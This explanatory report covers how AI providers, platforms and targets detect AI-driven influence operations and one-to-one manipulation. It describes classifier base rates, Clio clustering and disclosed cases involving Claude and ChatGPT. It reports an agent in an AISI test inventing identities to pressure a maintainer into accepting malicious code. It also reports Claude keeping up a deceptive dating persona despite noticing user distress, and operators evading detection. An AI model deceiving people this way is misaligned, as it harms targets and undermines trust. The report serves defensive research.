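# Detecting mass personalized manipulation through AI provider logs, platform takedowns and victims comparing notes

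## Who is in a position to notice mass personalized manipulation

Mass personalized manipulation is the use of an AI system to hold many private conversations over the same period, each adapted to one person and meant to change what that person believes or does through deception or other unfair means. Chatbot romance scams are the clearest existing example. Writers on the subject disagree about whether adding conversations makes a campaign more powerful or mainly makes it easier to catch.

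People who stress the power of mass personalized manipulation point to labor, since one human can keep up only so many convincing conversations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a single adversary operating thousands of AI personas, each with an invented name, history and manner, and testing message variants on real people at machine speed. Much of that is projection, but the persuasive skill it requires is well documented. In the four preregistered experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than highly incentivized human experts across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers 76,977 people in the UK and tested personalization among other techniques. Across its results, changes that packed more information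 into the model's replies also made them more persuasive. AI's advantage may therefore owe a good deal to its ready supply of facts, and less to tailoring than the word "personalized" suggests.

But every added conversation also exposes the campaign to one more person who may grow suspicious, and leaves more records with the companies that carry it. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a more general version of this objection, that people adapt to new tricks and society pushes back. The post answers that an AI could support many human proxies at once and concentrate on those who make progress. According to The Diplomat's *Facebook Publishes New Influence Operations Report* (2021), Facebook found that as automated detection of fake accounts spread, manipulators moved from a "wholesale" approach to a "retail" one, with smaller and more specific audiences,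 which suggests that large campaigns had become harder to sustain. But that finding predates cheap AI conversation, and someone with a language model can now tailor messages to each person at high volume.

### Private conversations and public posts

Everyone can see the same post in broadcast propaganda, so a journalist who finds one copy can search for the rest, and a rival can rebut it in public. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) mentions an Iranian operation that misspelled "U.S. Navy" as "U.S. navay", which let researchers trace each time someone had copied and pasted the text. A private message written for one reader has no copies to trace, and usually no one else sees it.

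Manipulators were approaching people individually before AI. Nimmo also cites an Iranian operation that used invented journalists to ask real people for interviews. Language models let one group sustain more of these approaches. A dating-app network that Anthropic banned in 2026 had used more than 4,700 AI personas on at least 25,000 people within two weeks.

Definitions of manipulation differ. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation together, as significant shifts of opinion through dialogue, especially through "non-transparent or unfair cognitive influence" and often against the target's interests. This definition also covers an honest argument that changes someone's mind. For detection, concealment matters most, because an observer could uncover a false identity, a hidden aim or an invented fact.

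An influence operation is a deceptive effort to sway opinions or behavior while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) includes secrecy in its definition, as does Nimmo. Facebook's *Threat Report Combating Influence Operations* defines influence operations as coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal, without requiring secrecy. All of these definitions concern politics or public debate, so they exclude romance scams, even those that operate the same way.

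### What the provider, the platform and the target can see

The person or group running a campaign is its operator. Three parties come into contact with the operator's work. The provider is the company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that runs the AI model and serves it to users. The platform is the service where people meet and exchange messages, such as Facebook, X or a dating app. The target is the person the campaign talks to or tries to influence, and a target who is harmed is a victim.

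| Observer | Sees | Does not see | A clue it might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompts, the model's replies, account data | What happens to the text after it leaves the service; work done on other models | A request to make a batch of posts look spontaneous |
| Platform | Accounts, their connections, the timing of their activity | Often, which model wrote the messages, or whether any model did | Many accounts created together and acting in step |
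| Target | One conversation in full | Every other conversation; who is really behind this one | A story that conflicts with what someone else heard |

The provider can see a campaign earliest, because its logs of prompts, replies and account data can capture the operator's planning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes this point about influence operations and adds that the company's visibility into an operation "ends once it's live". Operators also tell a model things that no platform or target would come across. In one case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that revealed their own security precautions.

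Provider logs are patchy. Operators may use different AI models at different stages of the work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, so each provider has only part of the record. An operator who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware leaves no provider logs at all. Even complete logs can fail to reveal deception. In the dating-app case, the target's messages were entered as prompts to Claude, Anthropic's model, so the provider held both sides of the chat. Yet the instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic no single exchange revealed the deception. Providers use classifiers, which automatically sort messages or accounts into categories such as suspect and not suspect, but a classifier that reads one exchange at a time would have had little evidence to use in this case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025)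 describes an approach based on patterns of behavior instead of isolated interactions.

Platforms rely heavily on behavioral signals, which are evidence from how accounts act (creation dates, timing, connections) rather than what they say. Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses the term coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. The definition requires fake accounts, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* explains, so some deceptive schemes fall outside it. Between 2017 and early 2021, Facebook removed more than 150 covert operations under this policy.

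Schroeder and colleagues observe that the method generally depends on accounts behaving too much alike for coincidence, and that AI personas with their own slang and posting rhythms can avoid this resemblance. If they are right, a platform can detect a large campaign only to the extent that its parts still share something, such as a creation date, a server or a habit. They also point out that platforms have a commercial reason to look less hard, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

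Targets are the only observers who know how the conversation bears on their own lives. They can ask for a video call, check a claimed employer, or notice that an old friend has begun to sound odd. But they can't see the conversations the campaign is holding with other people over the same period, so they have nothing to compare theirs with. In another case that Anthropic reported, an operator had Claude imitate a real Iranian activist in live chats with the activist's own contacts, and as far as the company knows, those people did not realize it. Any of them could have asked the activist directly, but none had an obvious reason to.

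### Two kinds of manipulator

*Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes present-day manipulation as largely the work of human operators using models as tools, and nearly all the evidence on detection concerns such cases. A model might also manipulate people to pursue its own aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such a model would need humans to act in the physical world until robots are good enough, and that influencing them could get it more data centers or lighter regulation.

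When the manipulator is the AI itself, different parties are in a position to notice. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice already knows it is an AI, so there is no fake account to unmask. The provider is also the platform, and the conversation may never pass through another company's service. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser turns him against a loyal aide. Comparing notes would not help him much, because the staff memos and constituent emails that seem to confirm the charge trace back to the same AI. The essay concedes that mass persuasion is harder for a model whose instances share no memory, though shared documents might serve instead.

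The closest thing to a real case is in the *Incident Report* (2026) from AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models. The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst sequence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to press the project's human maintainer to approve it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

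However, the agent was working on a task its testers had set, with internet access and some safety filters switched off, and AISI does not yet know how far the agent took its surroundings to be fictional. A human maintainer refused the code. Separately, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The incident is good evidence that a model can resort to manipulation unprompted. It offers little evidence about mass manipulation, because it involved only a handful of fake identities and very few people, or about models with goals nobody gave them, because the testers had set the task.

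### Detection, attribution and disruption

Detection means noticing that a campaign exists, attribution means establishing who runs it, and disruption means stopping it. Investigators often manage one without the others, and the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 include most of the combinations.

AI providers often depend on outside tips to detect manipulation. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda desk in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators, and a Kenyan account producing fake grassroots tweets after OpenAI warned it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Providers can also fail to identify everyone responsible. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which clients had paid. It banned the Kenyan account without learning who ran it.

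Disruption may be the least secure of the three, because someone who is banned can open another account. One operator in Bangladesh had rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts. A ban by itself also does not inform the people the campaign has already deceived.

These are also the campaigns that somebody caught, and Anthropic chose them as the most notable, so nobody can estimate from them what share of all campaigns goes unnoticed.

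### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo argues that outsiders cannot practically measure whether a live influence operation has changed minds, because they rarely know what the operator wanted and many other things shape opinion at the same time. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization of professional internet trolls, secretly called two opposing rallies in Houston, and the invitation to one suggested bringing firearms. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally, and an estimated 60 came to oppose them. Nobody was hurt, and it is unclear whether the organizers got what they wanted.

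The Breakout Scale measures how far a message traveled beyond the operation's own accounts, which is more visible. An investigator first finds the insertion point, the community or person where the operator planted the message. The investigator then looks for breakouts, moments when real people or news outlets carry the message to an audience the operation had not reached. The result is one of six categories, shown here with examples from Nimmo.

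| Category | What puts an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017: 15,000 tweets in minutes, silence within hours |
| Two | Spread on one platform, or several platforms without spread | A pro-Chinese-government spam network that drew reactions only from itself |
| Three | Spread on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
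| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | A fake story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior officials resigned |

A rating describes an operation at one moment, and it can rise and later fall. The Houston rallies count as Category Six because of the firearms, no matter how few people came.

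The scale is a poor fit for private conversations, because an operator who wants to recruit or defraud people one at a time doesn't need to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and proposes a framework that also counts individual exchanges between people and AI. It quotes Anthropic's April 2025 call for measures suited to operations that build relationships. The Iranian impersonation case illustrates the problem. Its operators held live conversations under a real man's name and compiled psychological dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran, yet Anthropic rated it Category Two.

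A low rating also affects who notices a campaign. Nimmo observes that operations seldom stay in Category Three, because a story that spreads across several platforms tends to attract technology reporters. A campaign that stays inside private chats gives those reporters nothing to pick up, so the provider, the platform and the targets have to notice it themselves.

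## How AI providers find manipulation in their logs

To find a campaign in its logs, a provider first uses software to filter the stored conversations and group related ones. Human investigators then look into whatever stands out, compare it with public posts and ban the accounts behind it. An outside tip can also lead them directly to the right account.

### What a provider keeps

Besides prompts and replies, provider logs can hold uploaded files and account details such as a phone number and the IP address of each session. How long a provider keeps them depends on its policy and the customer's contract. Anthropic, for instance, has "Zero Retention" customers, whom *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) excluded from its study of how people use Claude.

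How long a provider keeps its logs matters because some campaigns become visible only over weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Because both requests were on file, investigators could see that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. A provider that deleted conversations after a week would have had only the request about the status report.

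### Why a single flag proves little

Providers have too many conversations for people to read, so they use classifiers to screen them first. When manipulation is rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. For example, if 10,000 out of 100 million conversations are manipulative, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 9,900 manipulative conversations and about 100,000 others.

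| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 99,990 | 99,890,010 | 99,990,000 |
| All | 109,890 | 99,890,110 | 100,000,000 |

About 9% of the flags are right. Honest conversations outnumber manipulative ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces ten times as many false flags as correct ones. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need more than 9,000 hours, most of it spent reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the flags to be right.

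Providers can do much better by pooling the flags from each account's conversations. Suppose the same 100 million conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and 500 of those accounts hold all the manipulative ones. If investigators open a case only when an account has three or more flags, they still catch practically all 500. About one honest account in 900,000 would reach three flags by chance, so they would investigate only about six honest accounts.

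In practice, though, false alarms cluster in certain accounts. A novelist writing a con man's dialogue or a campaign office drafting slogans could set off the same classifier every day. A careful operator can also spread the work across so many accounts that none collects many flags. Pooling flags by account therefore helps less than calculated, and providers also look for signs that separate accounts belong to one network.

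### Linking accounts to one operator

Shared infrastructure is the most obvious link between accounts, so operators try to hide it. Anthropic found that they used virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from), foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and services that masked their internet addresses.

Operators took less care over their prompts. Some kept files of standing instructions and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. One file, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, gave Claude the same mission each time, a coordinated operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. In the operation that cloned an Iranian activist's account, the participants shared no account infrastructure, but investigators found the same playbook in every workspace. Working at scale encourages this repetition because writing new instructions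 for every batch is tedious.

Providers can also spot manipulation when accounts share an unusual subject. OpenAI banned users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay who were all producing comments in Argentinian Spanish about the arrest of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. Few people in those countries would have cared so much about Rudnev unless they were part of the operation. The Pakistani user prompted in English and the others mainly in Russian. One Russian speaker edited an article defending Rudnev the day before it appeared online, and other accounts in the network then linked to it in comments attacking *Rolling Stone* Argentina, which had covered the case.

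### Grouping similar conversations with Clio

Classifiers look for kinds of abuse that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic built Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") to bring up patterns that nobody had specified in advance, without staff reading the raw conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A language model summarizes the topic or task of each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio computes simpler attributes, such as the number of turns, directly.
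2. Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides these points into clusters, assigning each point to the cluster with the nearest average.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster that remains, and another check removes any that contain private information.
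5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing assistance down to narrow ones, and analysts browse them on a map.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, sorting the 100 million in the example above would cost about $49,000, which is cheap compared with 9,000 hours of human review. In a test on 19,476 artificial transcripts with known subjects, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

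Anthropic has also used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts that were producing spam with the free version of Claude, written to rank well in search engines. Each request on its own could have passed for ordinary copywriting, but an analyst browsing Clio's map might notice a large cluster of formulaic articles. Anthropic also uses Clio to look for unexpected activity before major world events, and to find out where its classifiers flag too much or too little.

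But sorting by topic can miss manipulation, because a scammer's romantic chat and a sincere user's chat with an AI companion have much the same topic and would probably land in the same cluster. The 94% figure doesn't show how well Clio could separate them.

Clio's privacy rules can also hide small campaigns. Clio drops clusters that are too small, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. Clio also drops clusters that come from only one account or a few. Five of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran through a single Claude account, so under these rules Clio would have shown them only if it had grouped them with other people's conversations. Loosening the rules would reveal more small campaigns but would also expose more of other users' private information.

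### From a lead to a ban

Once software or a tip has produced a lead, investigators have to work out what the accounts are doing and for whom. Operators often reveal this themselves. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, but repeatedly named their institutions, locations and roles in conversation. They also had it produce documents with official branding, which helped Anthropic tie each operation to a state body. Another group told its targets that it was a Hong Kong consultancy, but OpenAI noticed that its members wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China and kept mainland office hours.

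Investigators then look for the text in public. They can compare a post directly with their own model's reply to a suspected user, so they don't need a detector of AI-written text. Outsiders must guess whether an AI wrote a post. Naushad UzZaman of the company Blackbird.AI said in the news site Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that no reliable detector existed and that one was unlikely to appear.

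A user connected to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked OpenAI's model for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators found six of them on six different X accounts, none openly connected to Rybar. One tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The size of the audience probably mattered far more than what the AI wrote.

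Matching logged output to published text gets harder when operators edit it. Some remove em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. On a Ghanaian news site, this left one article garbled but still recognizable. Private messages usually have no public copy to match, so investigators may never learn whether the operator sent what the model wrote.

After banning the accounts, a provider usually uses what it has learned to build new detectors. Anthropic looks for what it calls behavioral signatures, which can include a recurring batch format or a distinctive script. OpenAI also uses each disruption to refine its defenses. These detectors should work well against an operator who returns with the same habits, but they offer less protection against methods no investigator has seen.

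### Nine operations and how Anthropic found them

Anthropic's September 2026 account of nine influence operations is unusually clear about where leads come from. Anthropic credits some finds to its "internal detections" and others to investigations, but it usually doesn't explain what prompted the investigations.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Size | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
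| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Outside tip, from All Eyes on Wagner | One Claude account; daily radio content | Four |
| French advertising agency | Ongoing investigation of the region | One Claude account; about 70 sites, 8,913 articles | Two |
| Turkish firm's election platform for Malaysia | Internal detection | One Claude account; about 1,000 fake X accounts | Two |
| Russian state-media desks | Internal detection | Four Claude accounts | None stated |
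| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Internal investigation | Three Claude accounts; paid promotion on over 100 channels | Three |
| False news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | 29 Claude accounts; at least 300 false stories | Three |
| Iranian exile opposition, including the cloned activist | Internal investigation | At least four staff of the group's media outlets | Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | Outside tip, from OpenAI | One Claude account; batches of 50 tweets | One |
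| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Internal investigation | One Claude account; about 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |

Two of the nine cases came from outside tips and another two from internal detections. The cases are hand-picked, so these proportions may not hold for Anthropic's finds in general. Still, Anthropic credits investigators or outsiders in most of the published cases, and nearly all the operations left public material for them to check.

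In the French case, a digital advertising agency called LKM Company used one account to have Claude write original articles and rewrite real journalists' stories for its false news sites. The agency gave each site invented reporters and a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the sites' content. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Its prompts always specified the same format, with exact character limits and three or four links to other articles on the same site, partly to raise the sites' search rankings.

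Anthropic was able to connect the sites to a single Claude account because the agency had registered their domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them all behind one deployment. Readers would have taken the sites for independent local newsrooms. On September 11, 2025, the agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The network ran 318 articles on Congo, typically favorable to the Congolese government, which suggested a client with an interest in the conflict but didn't identify one.

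Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the network had not yet built an authentic audience. However, the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the agency kept its access for at least eleven weeks after that three-minute burst, and its output reached about 20 languages.

The Bangladeshi operator worked alone, using a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image-generator prompts from Claude. The stories promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, to rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator said nobody knew the news was fake.

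The output Anthropic counted comes to about 100 batches, or three or four for each of the 29 accounts. An investigator would have learned very little from one account, but the batch format and the script connected them all. A second script queued videos on YouTube well in advance, so banning a Claude account would not remove the videos already queued.

In the Central African Republic, most of the material looked like an ordinary local journalist's work. The operator also seems to have done most of the planning before using Claude. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner, had investigated Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Wagner created and funded. The project's tip started Anthropic's review and independently confirmed who was involved.

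Once investigators knew where to look, they found logs of the Russian-speaking operator using Claude to draft staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator had also used Claude to draft a scoring system to help decide which employees to fire. When Claude flagged the political bias in the scoring, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. The operator also forged government documents. Claude refused, however, to name real people as militants, which the operator wanted in order to provoke the security forces into acting against them.

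In its tip about Kenya, OpenAI told Anthropic about somebody who kept returning to OpenAI's service after being caught. Anthropic then found an account that asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time, praising a minister for stopping an electricity price rise or claiming that the opposition was falling apart. The same person used the same template to advertise shops. Marketing agencies often ask for batches of posts, so a classifier would have had trouble telling this account from an honest one by the format of its requests. The account also asked for the tweets to look spontaneous, which was more suspicious, and OpenAI's tip added a history of abuse that Anthropic could not have found in its own logs.

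### Operators who wrote up their own work

Some people who run influence operations use ChatGPT for internal paperwork. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an early example. Staff of a Chinese operation that OpenAI named Sneer Review used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. OpenAI found that the operation's social media accounts behaved much as the review described.

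The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi also revealed a much larger operation. According to the status reports that OpenAI read, 300 people in one Chinese province worked on "cyber special operations", and other provinces had similar teams. Together, the teams used thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms. The reports described over 100 tactics for silencing critics, including forged documents and visits from operators posing as US immigration officials.

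OpenAI could check some of what the user had described. It found the campaign's rare anti-Takaichi hashtag on several platforms, posted by accounts mostly created in late October. The user had described an effort to spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and Voice of America had reported fake obituaries and gravestones in 2023. The user had also described fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names, and investigators found five for one dissident, all created on the same day.

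The status reports also recorded failures. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 had drawn over 300 shares or comments. Within days, platforms removed nearly 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi. An outsider would have struggled to learn any of this from public posts alone, particularly after the platforms deleted them.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another set of work reports, apparently from a private technology company working for Chinese provincial governments. One report analyzed Facebook in detail and recommended giving accounts believable daily lives, keeping backups and operating accounts separately so that the platform would not notice coordination. Meanwhile, the operators were posting on X that data centers raised ordinary Americans' electricity bills.

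The same publication covers a second Chinese cluster, which attacked US tariffs. OpenAI separately identified a group on X whose members falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data. It concluded that the group and the cluster probably belonged to one network, partly because the group's accounts repeatedly interacted with the cluster's accounts and amplified them. None of the group's posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so a search of the logs alone would have missed them. Because OpenAI was investigating critics of its own company and industry, its findings need outside confirmation, though it did publish screenshots. It gave the activity the lowest Breakout rating, Category One.

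### From a few posts to a false institute

A provider may start with a minor part of an operation. OpenAI's investigation, published in August 2026, began with AI-written posts on LinkedIn, Substack and other sites that promoted the "International Burke Institute". The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign of Russian. OpenAI followed the posts to the institute's website, which claimed an Israeli address and a long list of eminent experts, and featured an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

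None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models, so the investigators had to examine them as any outsider would. They traced 34 articles in a sample of 36 to other websites. The institute had credited a paper on migration to an Australian professor of food science. An article on German politics referred to the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated in the nickname of Germany's former government.

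Outsiders could add evidence that OpenAI did not have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Anyone on the list could have shown that the listing was false with one email, if asked.

The logs also connected the institute to a group of Telegram channels. One user had ChatGPT design logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States and other countries, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of their activity. These channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, many more than the institute had. OpenAI put the whole campaign at the lower end of Category Three. It could not establish how the Russian users were related to a handful of real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute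 at conferences.

### The October 2026 cases

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation, Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, Bogus Bylines. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

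Dark Clark ran a research organization in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented director, Mia Clark. Its local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operators' own reports discussed salaries, hiring and firing. Investigators concluded from those details that the Russians probably controlled the center and weren't merely working for it, according to *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article in 24 Chasa based on NBC News.

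The operators also boasted of impersonating a Peruvian education authority and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet had reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who supported Bandera from entry. OpenAI rated Dark Clark as Category Five, its first case at that level.

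Reports to a boss are unreliable evidence, though, because the writer wants to look successful. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. Internal reports also seemed to exaggerate results with misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The Peruvian claim is stronger than most because other people recorded the event and the reaction to it.

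The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran war and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets ran almost 100 of the articles. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* describes one of these journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer. Instagram publicly listed the Hoskins account as based in Iran, and X showed that the account there connected through an Android app for West Asia. An editor could have checked either page before accepting an article. The earliest piece OpenAI found dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the operation was exposed.

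Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that the Iranian operation's articles received a Breakout rating of Category Four and its social media comments a rating of Category Two. Editors published the articles, which gave them an audience the comments didn't reach.

### What the logs miss

Some of the missing evidence is in other companies' logs. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write image prompts that some other system presumably turned into pictures. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a Russian group used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each caught the same actor on their own service. Platforms can help fill the gaps. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI found a Russian account that was writing about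 African politics. Meta banned the Facebook pages that carried some of the account's work.

An operator may reach a model through a reseller, a company that buys access and sells it on. The provider may then see a single customer account shared by many users, and may not know who any of them are. Anthropic found one fraudulent group that advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' prompts to a different model, so those prompts would never have reached Anthropic's logs. The group also stole the Anthropic credentials of anyone who signed up. When a thief uses stolen credentials, the prompts appear in the logs under an innocent customer's name. In one hacking case, attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks.

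Where a provider has agreed to keep no records, a classifier could still examine messages as they pass through. But investigators who receive a tip a month later have no logs to search, and they can't combine weak signals from past conversations.

The largest gap in providers' logs is activity on models that operators run on their own machines. The Chinese status reports mention that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, language models that anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the posts it traced to the campaigns did not appear to come from its own models. It learned about the effort, which had hundreds of staff, from one person who wanted help writing reports. If that person had also used a local model for the reports, OpenAI's logs would have shown only the request for a plan that its model refused to write.

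## Three operations that ran AI conversations with individual people

Most of the operations disclosed by AI providers produced public posts or articles, so investigators could search for the text. Three others used AI to talk with people one at a time: a network of fake dating apps, the impersonation of an Iranian activist, and a romance scam run from Cambodia. These are the closest disclosed examples of mass private persuasion. In all three, how the operators organized the work revealed far more than anything the AI wrote to one person.

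### From managing personas to holding conversations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an earlier "influence-as-a-service" operation that ran over 100 personas on X and Facebook, apparently for paying clients in several countries. Claude, rather than a human account manager, decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, in keeping with that persona's politics. It also wrote the comments, wrote prompts for image generators and judged the pictures they produced.

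The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. The operator aimed for long-running contact rather than viral posts, and promoted moderate political views. An account that posts moderate opinions and doesn't respond to every post probably attracts little attention.

Anthropic investigated the case using Clio, classifiers and hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual conversations and then summarizes the summaries. This approach fits well because a request to decide whether one account should like one post means little by itself.

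But these personas mostly acted in public, where X, Facebook and anyone else could see them. Another operator that Anthropic caught in 2025 came closer to private persuasion, with a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for scammers. By April 2026, a studio in China was running AI personas that held private conversations on their own.

### The dating-app network

Anthropic calls this studio GTG-15001, one of the numbered labels it gives to groups that abuse AI. The studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, mainly for users in the United States, and then to play most of the people those users chatted with. It advertised the apps, which had names such as Romi, Kira and Dora, as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the network's roughly 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 targets.

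That comes to about 169,000 messages a day, or roughly two every second. Each person received at most about 94 messages on average, since there were at least 25,000 people. If a human needed one minute per message, the studio would have needed nearly 500 full-time workers for those two weeks. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* mentions a Chinese chat worker who did this work by hand, using a false name, age and marital status to keep one man paying. The man spent 39,327 yuan (about $5,500), and a court jailed the worker in July 2025.

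Claude did most of the talking on the apps, but the studio gave some jobs to people and to other AI models.

| Part of the operation | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude | Held the conversations as the AI personas |
| Human gig workers | Took live video calls, followed users on social media, sent some messages |
| A small model from another company | Suggested replies to the workers, scored faces for attractiveness, screened photos and voice |
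| An image-editing model | Made the personas' pictures |
| The apps' own software | Invented likes and profile visitors, played recorded "video", tracked suspicious users |

The studio hired the workers to make the apps seem authentic. It mixed their profiles into the same feed as the personas, at about one worker to three personas, and paid them for each message, call and follow. For each match, the small model generated three replies for the worker to choose from, and the chosen one replaced any reply that Claude was about to send. So a man who had seen a woman on live video knew she was real, but he didn't know who was writing to him.

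#### Why no single exchange revealed the fraud

Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charges for chatting were visible in any exchange. The studio had written a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. These instructions required the personas never to admit they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages.

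An honest companion app could use similar instructions, because its customers want a character who stays in role and the app has told them that the character is an AI. Whether a chat on Romi was play or fraud depended on what the app had told the user beforehand, and none of that appeared in the conversation.

The personas also didn't need to ask for money, because the app charged for the conversation itself. In most romance scams, the scammer eventually asks for a payment, which a classifier can look for. Here, a persona only had to keep the user talking. One user told CNA that $10 bought 500 coins, enough for about ten minutes of texting. The technology analyst Ma Rui distinguishes this from schemes that take $20,000 from someone's retirement account. Brian Hanley of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance finds it especially troubling that the studio built the deception into the product.

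Claude's reasoning, the working text that the model produces before it answers, contained one possible clue. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning yet still replied in persona. Even a few such passages could have given investigators a lead, but only if they had software searching for them.

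#### What the provider could see across the network

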